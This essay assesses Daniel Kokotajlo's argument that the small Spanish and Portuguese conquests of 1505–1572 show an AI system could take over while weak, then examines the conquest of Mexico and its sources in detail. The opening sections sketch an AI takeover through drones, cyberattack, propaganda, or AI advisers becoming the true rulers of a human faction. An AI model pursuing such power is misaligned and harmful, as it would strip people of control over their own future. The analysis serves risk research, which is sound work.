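# The Spanish and Portuguese conquests as precedents for AI takeover

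## The argument, and what it is meant to refute

Between 1505 and 1572, small forces from Spain and Portugal overthrew the two largest states in the Americas and seized ports around the Indian Ocean. Hernán Cortés and his allies took Tenochtitlan, the capital of the Aztec Empire, in 1521. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa in 1532, and over the next forty years the Spanish conquered what remained of the Inca state. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque set out to hold the harbours through which Indian Ocean trade passed.

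Historians have long argued about how so few men managed this. More recently, people who study the risks of artificial intelligence have joined in, because the conquests bear on how strong an actor has to be at the start to take over a society. A takeover means gaining control of a society against the will of those who ruled it, by force, deception or political means. The actor could be an army, a faction or an AI system with aims its makers never intended. Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020) that such an actor can start out surprisingly weak. He wrote the essay for AI Impacts, a group that researches the likely course of AI.

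### The three conquests

The Mexica were the Nahuatl-speaking people of Tenochtitlan, an island city of about 200,000 in a lake where Mexico City now stands. They and two neighbouring cities led what historians call the Aztec Empire. The empire collected tribute from hundreds of altepetl, the city-states of central Mexico, and left most of them under their own rulers.

The Inca came from the valley of Cuzco in southern Peru. In roughly the century before the Spanish arrived, they extended their rule along the Andes from what is now southern Colombia to central Chile. They governed their subjects more closely than the Mexica did, with state roads, provincial governors and a tribute paid mainly in labour.

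The Portuguese faced no single empire. The ports they wanted belonged to separate rulers, some of whom had more cannon than they did.

The figures below are Kokotajlo's, which he took from Wikipedia, except for the size of Atahualpa's army, which comes from a university textbook, Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*.

| Conquest | Years | Iberian force | Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
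| Central Mexico (Cortés) | 1519–1521 | About 500 at the landing; about 1,000 at the final siege, beside 80,000–200,000 local allies | An empire of several million; 80,000–300,000 warriors at the final siege |
| Peru (Pizarro) | 1532–1572 | 168 at the start | An empire larger than the Aztec; about 40,000 soldiers near Atahualpa when the Spaniards seized him |
| Indian Ocean ports (Albuquerque) | 1506–1513 | Usually about 1,000 | Several states, far richer and more populous than the force; no single total |

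The dates for the ports are approximate. Portugal had already sent a viceroy with a fleet in 1505, and Albuquerque secured Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, only in 1515. The ranges for Mexico are too wide to establish much beyond the order of magnitude. They do show that Cortés had somewhere between 80 and 200 local allies for every Spaniard at the last siege of Tenochtitlan, a fact that the phrase "a few hundred Spaniards" leaves out.

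### The argument in steps

Kokotajlo reasons from what the three expeditions had in common:

1. Within a few years, small Iberian forces conquered several huge regions.
2. They had a minuscule share of the world's resources and power. Reinforcements did come from home, but neither Spain nor Portugal threw anything like its whole strength into the war.
3. Their technology and their strategic and diplomatic skill were better than their opponents', though not by much. Steel armour, horses and gunpowder were new to the Mexica and the Inca, but an armoured man could still die and gunpowder was scarce. Against Albuquerque's enemies the gap was narrower still.
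4. They knew very little about their targets. Cortés had heard rumours of a rich empire, and he learned its politics as he marched.
5. They were disunited. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish army that came to arrest him, Pizarro's side fought a civil war in the middle of the conquest, and Albuquerque's rivals had him demoted.
6. So a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world, and quickly, in spite of all these handicaps.
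7. A small AI takeover in mildly favourable circumstances is therefore less implausible than people sometimes think.

Much of the argument depends on the third step, which Kokotajlo supports with a thought experiment. Suppose Cortés had found 500 local warriors, given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and left. They would have known the country far better than he did, yet Kokotajlo doubts that they would have taken Mexico. Equipment alone, then, cannot explain the conquest. He guesses that the missing factor was practice. The Spanish had conquered the Canary Islands and the Portuguese had spent generations seizing ports along the African coast, while the people they met had no experience of invaders like them.

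Kokotajlo draws a lesson for AI from each handicap. An AI system would not need fantastical weapons such as swarms of self-replicating machines. Better software for drones, missile defence, cyberattack and propaganda might be enough if the system were about as cunning relative to its opponents as Cortés was relative to his. It could start out ignorant, having inferred only a few facts about its creators, so long as it learned fast. It could have rivals among other AI systems. The war could also be between human factions. Kokotajlo imagines one with AI advisers defeating another without them, after which the advisers turn out to be the real rulers.

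He said in the essay that he was no historian and had not investigated the cases in detail, and he referred readers to the Wikipedia pages he had used. He had not heard of Albuquerque until the morning he began writing. He wrote that the cases prove nothing about AI, though he found them suggestive. After critics objected that epidemic disease was responsible for much of the conquerors' success, he added the qualification "In times of chaos & disruption, at least", then withdrew it after reading three history books.

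### The total-power view

Kokotajlo said afterwards that his essay was answering the claim that an actor can take over the world only if it has more power than all its opponents combined. He had heard this total-power view from several people, including Katja Grace of AI Impacts, who had commented on his draft, and the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano.

On this view, an actor could get far enough ahead to take over in two ways. It could start out enormous, as the United States or China would, or it could grow faster than everyone else for long enough to overtake them. An AI system could do the second only through an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI, and only if the explosion stayed in one place. People who hold this view expect it to spread across many firms and countries, so they think takeover by a single system is unlikely. The wording is Kokotajlo's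 paraphrase, so it is poor evidence of what Grace or Christiano would have said.

Kokotajlo calls a related argument "the China argument". Its premises are that China is far more capable than any individual human and that China cannot take over the world, and its conclusion is that an AI system would have to be far more capable than any human before it could. Kokotajlo thinks the argument wrongly assumes that the side with more total strength wins in a conquest. If that were true, Pizarro should have died in Peru within a week.

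This matters a great deal for estimating the danger. Kokotajlo's example was a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which considers AI systems that have already escaped control, are seeking power and have done at least a trillion dollars' worth of damage. Carlsmith gave such systems only a 40% chance of taking over. Kokotajlo thought that number was low, and he blamed the idea that an AI system must be more powerful than the rest of the world before it can win.

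The reply is logically valid, because the total-power view states a necessary condition for takeover, and one real takeover that didn't meet the condition would refute it. Whether the conquests are such cases depends on whose power one counts, and when. Kokotajlo later spoke of a force taking a region 10,000 times its size. That is about right for Cortés's 500 men against a population of several million, but it compares soldiers with everyone, including children. The figures in his essay for troops alone put the landing force at about a thousandth the size of Tenochtitlan's. By the final siege, his ranges for the sizes of the two armies overlap if Cortés's allies are included.

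A defender of the total-power view can therefore answer that Cortés won only once his coalition was about as strong as the enemy, much as the view predicts. But this defense makes the view much less reassuring. If an actor can borrow the power it needs from the society it means to rule, the fact that it started with 500 men is little evidence that the society is safe. The Mexican case seems to me to refute the view as a rule about starting strength, but much less clearly as a rule about the strength needed at the time of victory.

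One can also accept that an AI takeover would require the strength to defeat the whole world, and still worry. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AI systems could have that strength, and that discussion has to start from this possibility. Readers convinced by that essay don't need the example of Cortés to be worried. Kokotajlo's argument matters most to people who doubt that any AI system will become that strong and are therefore not worried.

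Another objection in the same debate is that an AI system short of total power would usually gain more by compromising with humans and other AI systems than by attacking them. Cortés had a peaceful way to profit, since the governor of Cuba had commissioned him to explore and trade, yet he gambled on conquest. But one reckless man's choice is weak evidence about what a calculating agent would do.

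### Three claims that readers run together

The claim that the conquistadors show AI could take over can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may do little to support another.

The argument can be read as saying that takeover by a small force is possible. The essay claims this, with the qualifier "occasionally". A single clear case would establish it, and the main dispute is whether the conquests in the Americas qualify, given the epidemics.

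The argument can also mean that a small force with a small advantage would probably succeed. Supporting that claim requires a success rate, and so a count of the expeditions that failed. Kokotajlo anticipated the charge of cherry-picking. Three such conquerors from one corner of Europe in one period, along with dozens of lesser ones, seemed to him like more than luck. He added that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two biggest in the Americas, and that there was no other region like the Indian Ocean where the Portuguese could have failed. He had also made a small prediction based on Cortés and Pizarro, that a similar story must exist somewhere at about the same time, and when he looked for one he found Albuquerque.

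That is a fair test of whether such successes cluster, but a bad test of how likely success is, because someone looking for one more success can find it however many attempts failed. One early critic of the essay drew a similar distinction. He fully agreed that small groups with little military advantage can take over large areas, but denied that a small advantage is often enough by itself.

It can also mean that the takeover would last. A lasting takeover disempowers a population, meaning that its members lose the ability to decide their own future, whether or not they survive. Seizing a capital does not establish that a takeover will last. Cuzco fell in 1533, but by Kokotajlo's own dates, Spanish dominance in Peru was not complete until 1572.

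In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo dates a takeover by its point of no return, the day on which people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. That day might come years before any AI system visibly rules anything. For a conquest, the equivalent is the moment after which the losing side can no longer reverse the outcome, even if the winner does not yet control everything. On this definition, slow consolidation does not count against a conquest. The definition is hard to apply, though, because one has to show that later resistance never had a real chance. In Peru, Manco Inca, whom the Spanish had installed as a puppet ruler, rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements before he gave up on retaking Cuzco. Anyone who puts the point of no return at Atahualpa's capture has to explain why that rebellion was bound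 to fail.

### Why the conquerors' accounts flatter the conquerors

Much of the eyewitness testimony comes from Spaniards seeking rewards from the Crown. After an expedition, a conqueror sent the Crown a report called a *probanza de mérito*, or proof of merit. According to the Far Outliers blog post *Origins of the Conquistador Genre* (2012), these reports described new lands, especially any with settled populations and precious metals, and petitioned for offices, titles and pensions. Conquerors therefore had a strong incentive to emphasize their own deeds and leave out everyone else's.

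The historian Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, begins by attacking the idea that a few exceptional men carried out the conquest. *Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, an archaeology article that follows him, traces that idea mostly to the survival of conquistadors' petitions in Spanish archives. It argues that Cortés and Pizarro followed a pattern set by dozens of earlier conquistadors.

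This bias affects some parts of Kokotajlo's argument more than others. The number of Spaniards is fairly reliable, at least in Peru, where records list the men who received a share of Atahualpa's ransom. Estimates of enemy armies are much less reliable, since a larger enemy made a petition more persuasive. The claim about superior cunning is the most vulnerable, because a captain could have presented a lucky break or his allies' decision as his own plan, making the record show more strategy than there was. Kokotajlo's later reading does not fully correct for this, because one of his three books was *The Conquest of Mexico and the Conquest of Peru*, evidently William Prescott's histories from the 1840s, which rely heavily on Spanish chronicles.

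The allies' records have to be read with similar care. Tlaxcala was the state that gave Cortés his most important support. Its nobles petitioned the Crown for privileges too, and the painted history they commissioned puts Tlaxcalans at the centre of the war.

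## Mexico, 1519 to 1521

The three cities at the head of the Aztec Empire, Tenochtitlan, Texcoco and Tlacopan, had fought wars together since about 1428 and divided the tribute from their conquests. By 1519 Tenochtitlan was by far the strongest. Its Mexica king gave other city-states (altepetl) much the same choice. They could join peacefully and pay tribute every year, or fight, be brutally defeated and pay afterwards. Either way, they owed the Mexica goods and labour. They kept their own warriors but had to send them when the Mexica went to war.

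This let the Mexica hold a large territory with few garrisons and hardly any officials. But it worked only as long as subject rulers believed that the Mexica would send an army against them if they rebelled. According to the historian Robert McCaa (1994), in *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe*, a new king in Tenochtitlan would quickly raid subject towns to establish his authority. If the Mexica looked weak, a tributary had an obvious reason to stop sending tribute. It also already had a government and an army, so it could change sides as a whole without first organising a revolt.

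Some neighbours had never submitted to the Mexica. The most important was Tlaxcala, east of the capital, which Mexica conquests had surrounded and largely cut off from trade. Tlaxcala also relied on allies to hold its territory. An archaeologist's account from Oxford University Press (2021) describes Tlaxcala's alliance with the Otomi, a people on its northern side. It portrays the Otomi as well connected to the region's trade, not as the rough frontiersmen of older histories. Central Mexico had coalitions and wars before the Spanish arrived.

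### The landing, and war with Tlaxcala

Cortés landed on the Gulf coast in April 1519. The governor of Cuba, Diego Velázquez, had authorised him to explore and to bring back captives to work on the island. The licence did not cover conquest or settlement, and Velázquez had tried to revoke it before the fleet left. Cortés was therefore a rebel, and he first sought a basis in Spanish law for his expedition. He founded a town, Veracruz, and had it elect him magistrate so that he could claim to answer directly to the king. In July he sent one ship to Spain to plead his case and disabled the others so that nobody could sail back to Cuba.

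After that, Cortés needed a conquest big enough to earn a pardon. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Vinci Non Possum* (1940) argues that he had to win or face execution by his rival. This helps explain why he took risks that a man with a safe way home might have refused.

Cortés was lucky to have two interpreters. Gerónimo de Aguilar was a Spaniard who had learned Maya, and Malintzin, a young woman whom the Maya of Potonchán had given to the expedition as a slave, spoke both Maya and Nahuatl. Through them he learned at Cempoala, a coastal tributary of the Aztec Empire, how much the empire's subjects resented it.

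When the Spaniards and warriors from the coast reached Tlaxcala in September, the Tlaxcalans attacked. They seem to have taken the strangers for vassals of the Mexica. Bernal Díaz del Castillo, one of Cortés's soldiers, put the Tlaxcalan army at 50,000 in memoirs he wrote decades later, though pride probably led him to exaggerate. The Spaniards held out on a hilltop for about two weeks and raided the countryside. Cortés told the king that he had burned more than ten villages while their warriors were away, including one with over 3,000 houses.

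Tlaxcala was a union of four altepetl, or city-states, and its leaders disagreed about whether to keep fighting the Spaniards. Ross Hassig, an anthropologist who studies Aztec warfare, reconstructs the quarrel from Díaz's account. The rulers ordered their general, Xicotencatl the Younger, to stop fighting. He refused, and they repeated the order four times before telling the army to disobey him. He gave in when the men of one province and the allied troops from Huejotzingo went home. Maxixcatzin, the ruler of Ocotelolco, became the leading advocate of an alliance with the Spaniards.

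The historian Camilla Townsend, in *Burying the White Gods* (2003), thinks the burned villages persuaded Tlaxcala to ally with the Spaniards. Tlaxcala already had one powerful enemy and could not cope with another. University of Texas Libraries' *Invasion of Mexico* notes that Tlaxcala's rulers offered their daughters in marriage to seal the pact, which suggests that they also wanted to bind the newcomers to their dynasties. The alliance gave them new military help against Tenochtitlan and gave Cortés the manpower he lacked. According to HistoryNet, tens of thousands of local people eventually helped him as warriors, porters and labourers, and supplied him with food.

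### Cholula and the entry into Tenochtitlan

In October the combined force reached Cholula, a large city allied with the Mexica, and massacred several thousand of its people. Cortés said he had discovered a plan to ambush him. Townsend accepts that Cholula did organise an attack, while other historians suspect that the Tlaxcalans supplied the story. The Tlaxcalans benefited from the massacre because Cholula was a hostile neighbour. The killings could reflect Cortés's habit of using terror, a Tlaxcalan plan to use him, or both.

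Moctezuma II, the Mexica king, knew a good deal about the approaching army. He had kept watch on the coast since the first Spanish ship appeared in 1517. When Cortés landed, Moctezuma sent painters to record the numbers of men, horses and boats, and messengers followed the march from town to town. He offered the Spaniards annual tribute if they would turn back, and Townsend believes he tried at least twice to have them killed on the way. Yet on 8 November 1519 he let a few hundred Spaniards and about 6,000 indigenous warriors into the city.

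Townsend explains this by the way the empire worked. Moctezuma had learned that the Spaniards won battles in open country. He could probably have overwhelmed them with numbers, but only with heavy losses, within sight of his capital and in front of tributaries who obeyed him because he won. Such a victory might have set off the revolt he feared. Francisco López de Gómara, Cortés's former chaplain, gave a similar reason in 1552. The explanation is still a guess about one man's thinking, since his advisers died in the war and left no testimony.

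### When did Cortés seize Moctezuma?

In the traditional story, Cortés took Moctezuma hostage within a week and ruled the empire through him for more than five months. Most of this comes from Cortés himself. The historian Francis Brooks has argued that the arrest happened much later, and Townsend agrees, dating it to April 1520.

There is a lot of circumstantial evidence. Cortés sent no word of his triumph to anyone during those months, although he had men who could build ships. His letter describes Moctezuma as a prisoner in one passage and as a ruler in charge of his affairs in another. Andrés de Tapia, one of his captains, recalled that no Spaniard went a musket shot from their quarters without permission. The *Annals of Tlatelolco*, the earliest known indigenous account, also places the arrest late, some time after Cortés found in the spring that he had to leave for the coast. Later indigenous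 accounts, however, give the early date.

Cortés had a strong legal motive to backdate the event. The Spanish king could annex a country only if it submitted voluntarily or he took it in a just war. If Moctezuma had sworn loyalty in November, then the Mexica who fought the Spaniards in 1520 were rebels, and a war against them was lawful.

If Cortés captured Moctezuma in November and governed Mexico through him until May, a few hundred men controlled several million people by holding their ruler captive. Kokotajlo took this traditional story from his reading, and it was part of his reason for thinking that Cortés had more than a one in ten chance of winning without smallpox, and possibly better than an even chance. If Brooks and Townsend are right, the Spaniards spent most of those months as guests who depended on the city for food, and that part of Kokotajlo's reasoning fails.

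### Narváez, the massacre and the flight

In April 1520, about 1,400 soldiers landed near Veracruz under Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Velázquez had sent to arrest Cortés. According to most accounts, Moctezuma heard of them first and told Cortés. Cortés probably put Moctezuma in irons at this point, since a captive king would impress the newcomers and might hold off an uprising.

Cortés left Pedro de Alvarado in the city with about 80 men and marched to the coast with around 240. He won over some of Narváez's officers with promises of gold, attacked the camp at night in late May, and captured Narváez, who lost an eye. Most of the defeated army then joined him. This victory may be the best evidence of his ability as a leader, because hundreds of men who had come to arrest him witnessed it, so the story does not depend only on his own account.

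While Cortés was away, the Mexica held the festival of Toxcatl. Alvarado had the exits of the courtyard closed and ordered his men to kill the dancers, among them many nobles and warriors. He claimed he was forestalling a revolt. Whether or not one had been planned, the killings started one. Cortés returned on 24 June with about 1,300 soldiers and 2,000 Tlaxcalans. The Mexica, who had already stopped supplying the Spaniards with food, let him in, and a few days later they closed the roads and raised the bridges. Moctezuma died soon afterwards. The Spaniards said his own people had stoned him, and the Mexica said the Spaniards had murdered him. Moctezuma's brother Cuitlahuac took command.

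On the night of 30 June, the Spaniards tried to escape along a causeway, and the Mexica caught them. Townsend estimates that 400 to 600 Spaniards and at least 1,000 Tlaxcalans died. The American Historical Association says Cortés lost two thirds of his men, and some estimates go as high as 1,200 Spaniards and 4,000 Tlaxcalans.

The survivors headed for Tlaxcala, where the previous year's argument over the Spaniards resumed. The Mexica were urging the other states to unite against the invaders. Xicotencatl wanted to abandon the Spaniards, but Maxixcatzin argued for keeping the alliance and won. The Tlaxcalans later claimed that they had set terms then, including freedom from tribute and a share of the spoils. Whatever the exact terms were, Cortés was in a weak position to bargain. If the vote had gone the other way, the expedition would very likely have ended there.

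### The smallpox of 1520

Smallpox appeared on Hispaniola in December 1518 and spread to Cuba, according to Indigenous Mexico's *Smallpox Comes to the Americas (1507-1524)*. Narváez's fleet brought it to the mainland. Lucas Vázquez de Ayllón, a judge who sailed with the fleet, wrote in August 1520 that Cuban auxiliaries had infected the people of the coast. Several Spanish chroniclers instead blame an enslaved African in Narváez's party. The disease moved inland to Tlaxcala over the summer and reached Tenochtitlan in September or October. A Nahuatl account says it lasted sixty days there before moving towards Chalco.

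The epidemic therefore cannot explain how Cortés got into the city or defeated Narváez, and it came too late to help him on 30 June. The main outbreak had been over for about six months when the siege began in May 1521, although textbooks often leave the impression that smallpox broke out inside the besieged city.

Smallpox killed people on both sides. Cuitlahuac died around the end of November, after reigning for eighty days, and his small son also died. The disease killed Maxixcatzin in Tlaxcala and several lords of Chalco. Few Spaniards fell ill, because smallpox was a common childhood disease in Spain and nearly every adult had already had it.

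Brooks, who also questioned the early arrest, denied that there was a catastrophe. He called the epidemic "a mild attack of smallpox, such as occurred in contemporary Europe". In his view, the stories of mass death went back to Toribio de Motolinía, a Franciscan friar who compared Mexico's sufferings to the ten plagues of Egypt. He argued that López de Gómara copied Motolinía and Díaz copied López de Gómara, so the later accounts did not independently confirm the first.

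McCaa set out with some sympathy for this argument and ended up rejecting it. He found testimony that could not have come from Motolinía:

- Vázquez de Ayllón reported great harm from smallpox within months of the landing.
- Cortés, in a letter of May 1522, compared the disease to what had happened on the Caribbean islands, where the native population had nearly died out.
- Peter Martyr, a chronicler in Spain who died in 1526, recorded that Cuitlahuac had died of smallpox.
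- Nahuatl annals, which usually noted only disasters that lasted a year or more, made smallpox the main event of 1520. One of them mentions the pox and leaves out the war.

He also showed that Brooks had relied on a corrupted text. Motolinía wrote that half the people died in some provinces, but a careless editor, probably working in Spain, changed this to more than half in most provinces.

The disease could be so much worse in Mexico than in Spain partly because everyone fell ill at once. Nobody was left to fetch water or make food, and according to the Nahuatl account, many people starved. McCaa cites an outbreak among the Hopi of Arizona in 1898 and 1899. Of 421 patients who accepted nursing, 24 (6%) died. In a settlement about half that size, where people refused nursing, 163 (74%) died. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but so large a gap suggests that nursing made a difference.

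McCaa thinks the death toll must lie between a tenth and a half of the population, perhaps near the middle of that range, but he does not claim to know it. The conquistador Bernardino Vázquez de Tapia testified in the 1540s that more than a quarter had died. PBS's *How smallpox devastated the Aztecs* says that Tenochtitlan lost 40% of its people in a year, which is possible but more exact than the sources allow. McCaa's case that there was a catastrophe is much stronger than the case against it, but nobody has settled how large it was.

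Even if smallpox killed the same proportion of Cortés's allies and enemies, leaving the ratio between them unchanged, it could still have helped him by killing rulers. The Mexica king Cuitlahuac had just beaten the Spaniards and was rallying the other states when he died. His successor, the young and untried Cuauhtemoc, had no time to make the usual show of force against the tributaries. Meanwhile, Cortés was choosing new rulers for neighbouring towns whose lords had died. He told the Spanish king that the towns had asked him to.

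### Texcoco and the new coalition

Within days of reaching Tlaxcala, Cortés began attacking towns that sided with the Mexica. The Mexica offered a year's relief from tribute to those who refused to join him, but this was worth little to rulers whose towns the Spaniards burned for receiving Mexica envoys. Ships also kept arriving on the coast with men, horses and powder, seven in the middle of 1520 and three more early in 1521. Aguilar, a conquistador who later became a friar (not the interpreter of the same name), remembered that the ships came first and the towns offered peace afterwards.

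Texcoco was a bigger prize because it was one of the empire's three ruling cities. Its king, Nezahualpilli, had died in 1515 and left many sons by different mothers. Moctezuma backed one of them, his nephew Cacama. A younger half-brother, Ixtlilxochitl, rebelled and held the northern part of the kingdom. After Cacama died in Spanish hands in 1520, another brother, Coanacoch, took the throne and sided with the Mexica.

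Cortés approached Texcoco at the end of December 1520. Coanacoch fled across the lake to Tenochtitlan, and Texcoco did not resist. One reason, according to Díaz, was that many warriors were still too weak from smallpox to fight. The family quarrel was probably another. Cortés put a friendly brother of Coanacoch on the throne, and after that brother died, Ixtlilxochitl became the leading figure on the Spanish side. He brought warriors, canoes and labourers, and gave Cortés a base on the lake shore opposite Tenochtitlan. For Ixtlilxochitl's party, the war was a way to win a succession that Moctezuma had decided against them.

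Much of the detail about Ixtlilxochitl comes from his descendant, the historian Fernando de Alva Ixtlilxochitl. He had access to old codices that are now lost, but he also had a family reputation to protect, so his account of his ancestor's heroic deeds is less reliable than the broad outline of events.

Not every ally was reliable. Xicotencatl left the army in May 1521 and went home, and Cortés had him hanged.

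### The siege

The siege lasted from 26 May to 13 August 1521. At a muster on 28 April, Cortés had counted roughly 900 men: 86 horsemen, 118 crossbowmen and gunners, and about 700 foot soldiers with swords and shields. The table compares this force with the earlier ones.

| | Landing, April 1519 | Return to the city, June 1520 | Siege, 1521 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaniards | 450–600 | About 1,300, plus 80 already there | 900–1,300 |
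| Horses | 16 | 96 | 86 |
| Indigenous allies | None | 2,000 with Cortés, and several thousand already there | 50,000–200,000 |
| Brigantines | None | None in use | 13 |
| Result | Foothold on the coast | The Mexica drove them out | Tenochtitlan fell |

Macmillan gives about 75,000 allies at the start of the siege. Even if the lowest estimate is right, at least 97% of the attacking army was indigenous. The highest estimate for the defenders, 300,000 warriors, cannot be for Tenochtitlan alone, because it exceeds the city's whole population.

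Comparing the siege with June 1520 is more useful than comparing it with the landing. When the Mexica drove Cortés out that June, he had about as many Spaniards as at the siege, perhaps more, and slightly more horses. He lacked the large coalition and control of the lake, and the Mexica had not yet lost anyone to smallpox. These changes all came within a year, so one can't separate their effects, but the number of Spaniards evidently did not decide the result.

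The attackers advanced along the causeways and cut off food and water. On 30 June 1521, a year after the flight, the Mexica trapped part of the army inside the city. They captured and sacrificed between 40 and 66 Spaniards, and killed or captured about 2,000 of the Spaniards' allies. The *Lienzo de Tlaxcala*, a painted history commissioned by Tlaxcala's nobles, shows indigenous warriors holding up a wounded Cortés and fighting off his attackers. *Behind-the-Scenes of the Spanish Conquest* points out that Cortés left this rescue out of his account. Each version flatters the people who produced it, although Cortés had more to lose by admitting that Tlaxcalans had saved him.

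Many allies then went home. The usual explanation is that Mexica priests had promised victory within eight days, and the allies returned when that time passed without one. But Townsend points out that in Cortés's letter, the surrounding towns return immediately after a ship arrives with powder and crossbows. Either way, the allies were still deciding for themselves whether the war was worth continuing. Cuauhtemoc surrendered on 13 August.

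### Steel, cotton, powder and ships

Mexica warriors fought with wooden swords edged with obsidian, a volcanic glass. A fresh edge could cut as well as steel, but it broke against metal. Steel swords lasted longer, and Spanish foot soldiers could thrust with them in a tight formation that left no room to swing. This gave the Spanish an advantage in long fights at close quarters. The Mexica recognized this and quickly began using captured weapons.

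Armour probably saved more Spanish lives. Townsend notes that indigenous archers could shoot six times as fast as a Spanish gunner, but that their arrows did little against metal. Cortés did not lose a man until several weeks into the campaign of 1521. Metal armour was hot and heavy, though, and many Spaniards changed to the quilted cotton that local warriors wore. It stopped most arrows but not crossbow bolts or bullets, so the Spaniards could wear it without losing their advantage in weapons.

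Crossbows and guns killed at a distance, and the Nahuatl accounts describe both with dread. But crossbowmen and gunners together made up only about an eighth of the Spaniards at the April muster, and the army had only about half a ton of powder. The Mexica adapted by zigzagging their canoes so that gunners could not aim, and they sometimes brought down a horseman with long spears. They could copy tactics faster than equipment. When they captured a cannon, they had no powder for it, so they sank it in the lake. Captured crossbowmen either shot for them or taught them to shoot, but the bolts went astray.

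Spanish engineering could also fail. During the siege, carpenters built a catapult, but its stone went almost straight up and landed in the wrong place. Cortés thought it had at least terrified the enemy. In the Mexica account, the Spaniards stood around it arguing and jabbing their fingers at one another.

The thirteen brigantines, small ships with sails, oars and guns, probably mattered more than any other piece of equipment. Tenochtitlan stood in a lake, and in 1520 Mexica canoes had attacked the causeways from both sides. Shipwrights prepared the brigantines' timbers in Tlaxcala, and thousands of porters carried them over the mountains to Texcoco. The ships ran down canoes, protected the causeways and stopped supplies from reaching the city. The Mexica lured two of them into the shallows and captured them, but could not regain control of the lake.

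The ships' design was Spanish, and nobody in Mexico could have copied it in time, but the allies supplied the labour, the food and the harbour. Townsend likewise argues that a few hundred Spaniards could break an enemy line in battle but needed thousands of allies behind them to make use of the gap.

### The returning god

Townsend disputes a famous explanation of the conquest, that the Mexica lost their nerve because they expected the god Quetzalcoatl to return from the east in 1519 and mistook Cortés for him. She argues that there is little evidence that anyone in Mexico seriously believed the Spaniards were gods, and no real evidence that the prophecy existed before the conquest.

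Cortés, who was not a modest man, never claimed in his letters that people took him for a god. López de Gómara, who helped put the idea into print in 1552, had never been to Mexico. The full story of Quetzalcoatl's return first appears in the *Florentine Codex*, which the friar Bernardino de Sahagún compiled with Nahua assistants and edited in the 1560s. Susan Gillespie, who studied the sixteenth-century texts that mention the god, found parts of the story in earlier texts but never the whole. In the codex, the Mexica also mistake an earlier explorer, Juan de Grijalva, for Quetzalcoatl in 1518, which weakens the claim that Cortés happened to arrive on the date of the god's expected return. Cholula, where Quetzalcoatl's cult was strongest, was the one city that organised an attack on Cortés during his march.

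Sahagún's assistants had a reason to believe that Tenochtitlan's nobles and priests had read the omens and been paralysed by them. The assistants were the sons and grandsons of these nobles and priests, and the story was kinder to their elders, who might otherwise have been blamed for failing to see the invasion coming.

One piece of evidence suggests that the Nahuas did see the Spaniards as gods. They called them *teotl*, which Spanish dictionaries translate as "god". But the word also covered sorcerers and people who played gods in ceremonies. Díaz tells a story in which Cortés sends out an old musketeer, lame, scarred and blind in one eye, to pass for a *teotl* and frighten the enemy. The joke works only if the word could mean something strange and dangerous. Some scholars still think that a version of the myth existed before 1519. If so, it had little effect on the fighting, since Mexica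 warriors often killed Spaniards with a blow to the back of the head, the way they killed criminals.

Cortés's opponents look much more capable without the myth. They gathered intelligence, changed their tactics and drove him out once, so superstition did not keep them from resisting and does not explain his victory.

### How much of it was Cortés?

Older histories, of which Prescott's is the best known, gave Cortés most of the credit, but Restall gives him very little. HistoryNet reports that Restall considers Cortés "a mediocre captain" who was extremely lucky and survived a war between indigenous states. Kirkus Reviews summarises Restall as arguing that the leaders of those states had been waiting for a chance to rise against Moctezuma. Hassig's *Mexico and the Spanish conquest* similarly describes the outcome as a victory of Indians over other Indians that the Spaniards managed to exploit.

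Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, reports that Restall now regrets using the phrase "native allies", because it was often local leaders who recruited the Spaniards.

Calling Cortés "mediocre" seems too harsh. He took over an army sent to arrest him, and after the disaster of June 1520 he rebuilt a coalition in less than a year. He was good at getting other people to fight for him, even if he often misunderstood their reasons. But he did not create the coalition alone. Tlaxcala's rulers twice decided to work with him despite their own general's objections, and Texcoco was divided before he had heard of the city.

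Townsend disagrees with the other revisionists about technology. She accepts that Cortés would have lost without allies, but argues that Spanish weapons and ships kept those allies loyal. Her argument explains why towns joined the Spaniards in 1521 better than it explains Tlaxcala's support. When Tlaxcala took the Spaniards back in July 1520, Spanish weapons had just failed to save them. Tlaxcala more likely took them back because it feared Mexica revenge and saw a chance to destroy an old enemy.

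She also argues that the conquest was inevitable, because if Cortés had failed, another expedition would have followed. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that 500 men could have taken Mexico with no more Spaniards to follow them. On her account, the people around the lake joined Cortés partly because they saw ship after ship arrive and realised that more could come. If she is right, the conquest is weaker evidence for what a small force can do on its own.

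## Peru, 1532 to 1572

Peru is a better test than Mexico of what a small force can do by itself, because Pizarro had no allied army when he seized Atahualpa. Keeping the country was harder, and took thousands more Spaniards and the help of Andean peoples who had their own quarrels with the Inca.

### A succession without a rule

Lakeman (2025), in *Conquest of the Incas*, estimates that about 100,000 ethnic Incas ruled 8 to 10 million subjects. According to Macmillan, the Incas divided their empire into four regions and eighty provinces, and their officials kept accounts on khipus, sets of knotted, coloured cords. World History Encyclopedia's *Pizarro & the Fall of the Inca Empire* describes the empire as a fragile, loose collection of conquered states that obeyed because the Inca army was strong. Both descriptions are probably right. Orders travelled well along the state roads, but many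 of the people who carried them out felt no loyalty to the dynasty.

No fixed rule decided which son succeeded a ruler. The ruler named an heir, priests tested the choice by reading omens, and the noble families of Cuzco backed the sons of their own women. A custom that scholars call split inheritance also kept rulers away from the capital. Macmillan's *The Fall of the Incas* explains that a new ruler did not inherit his father's estates, so he had to win his own beyond the old frontier. Huayna Capac, the last ruler of the undivided empire, therefore spent years fighting in what is now Ecuador with his son Atahualpa and a large army.

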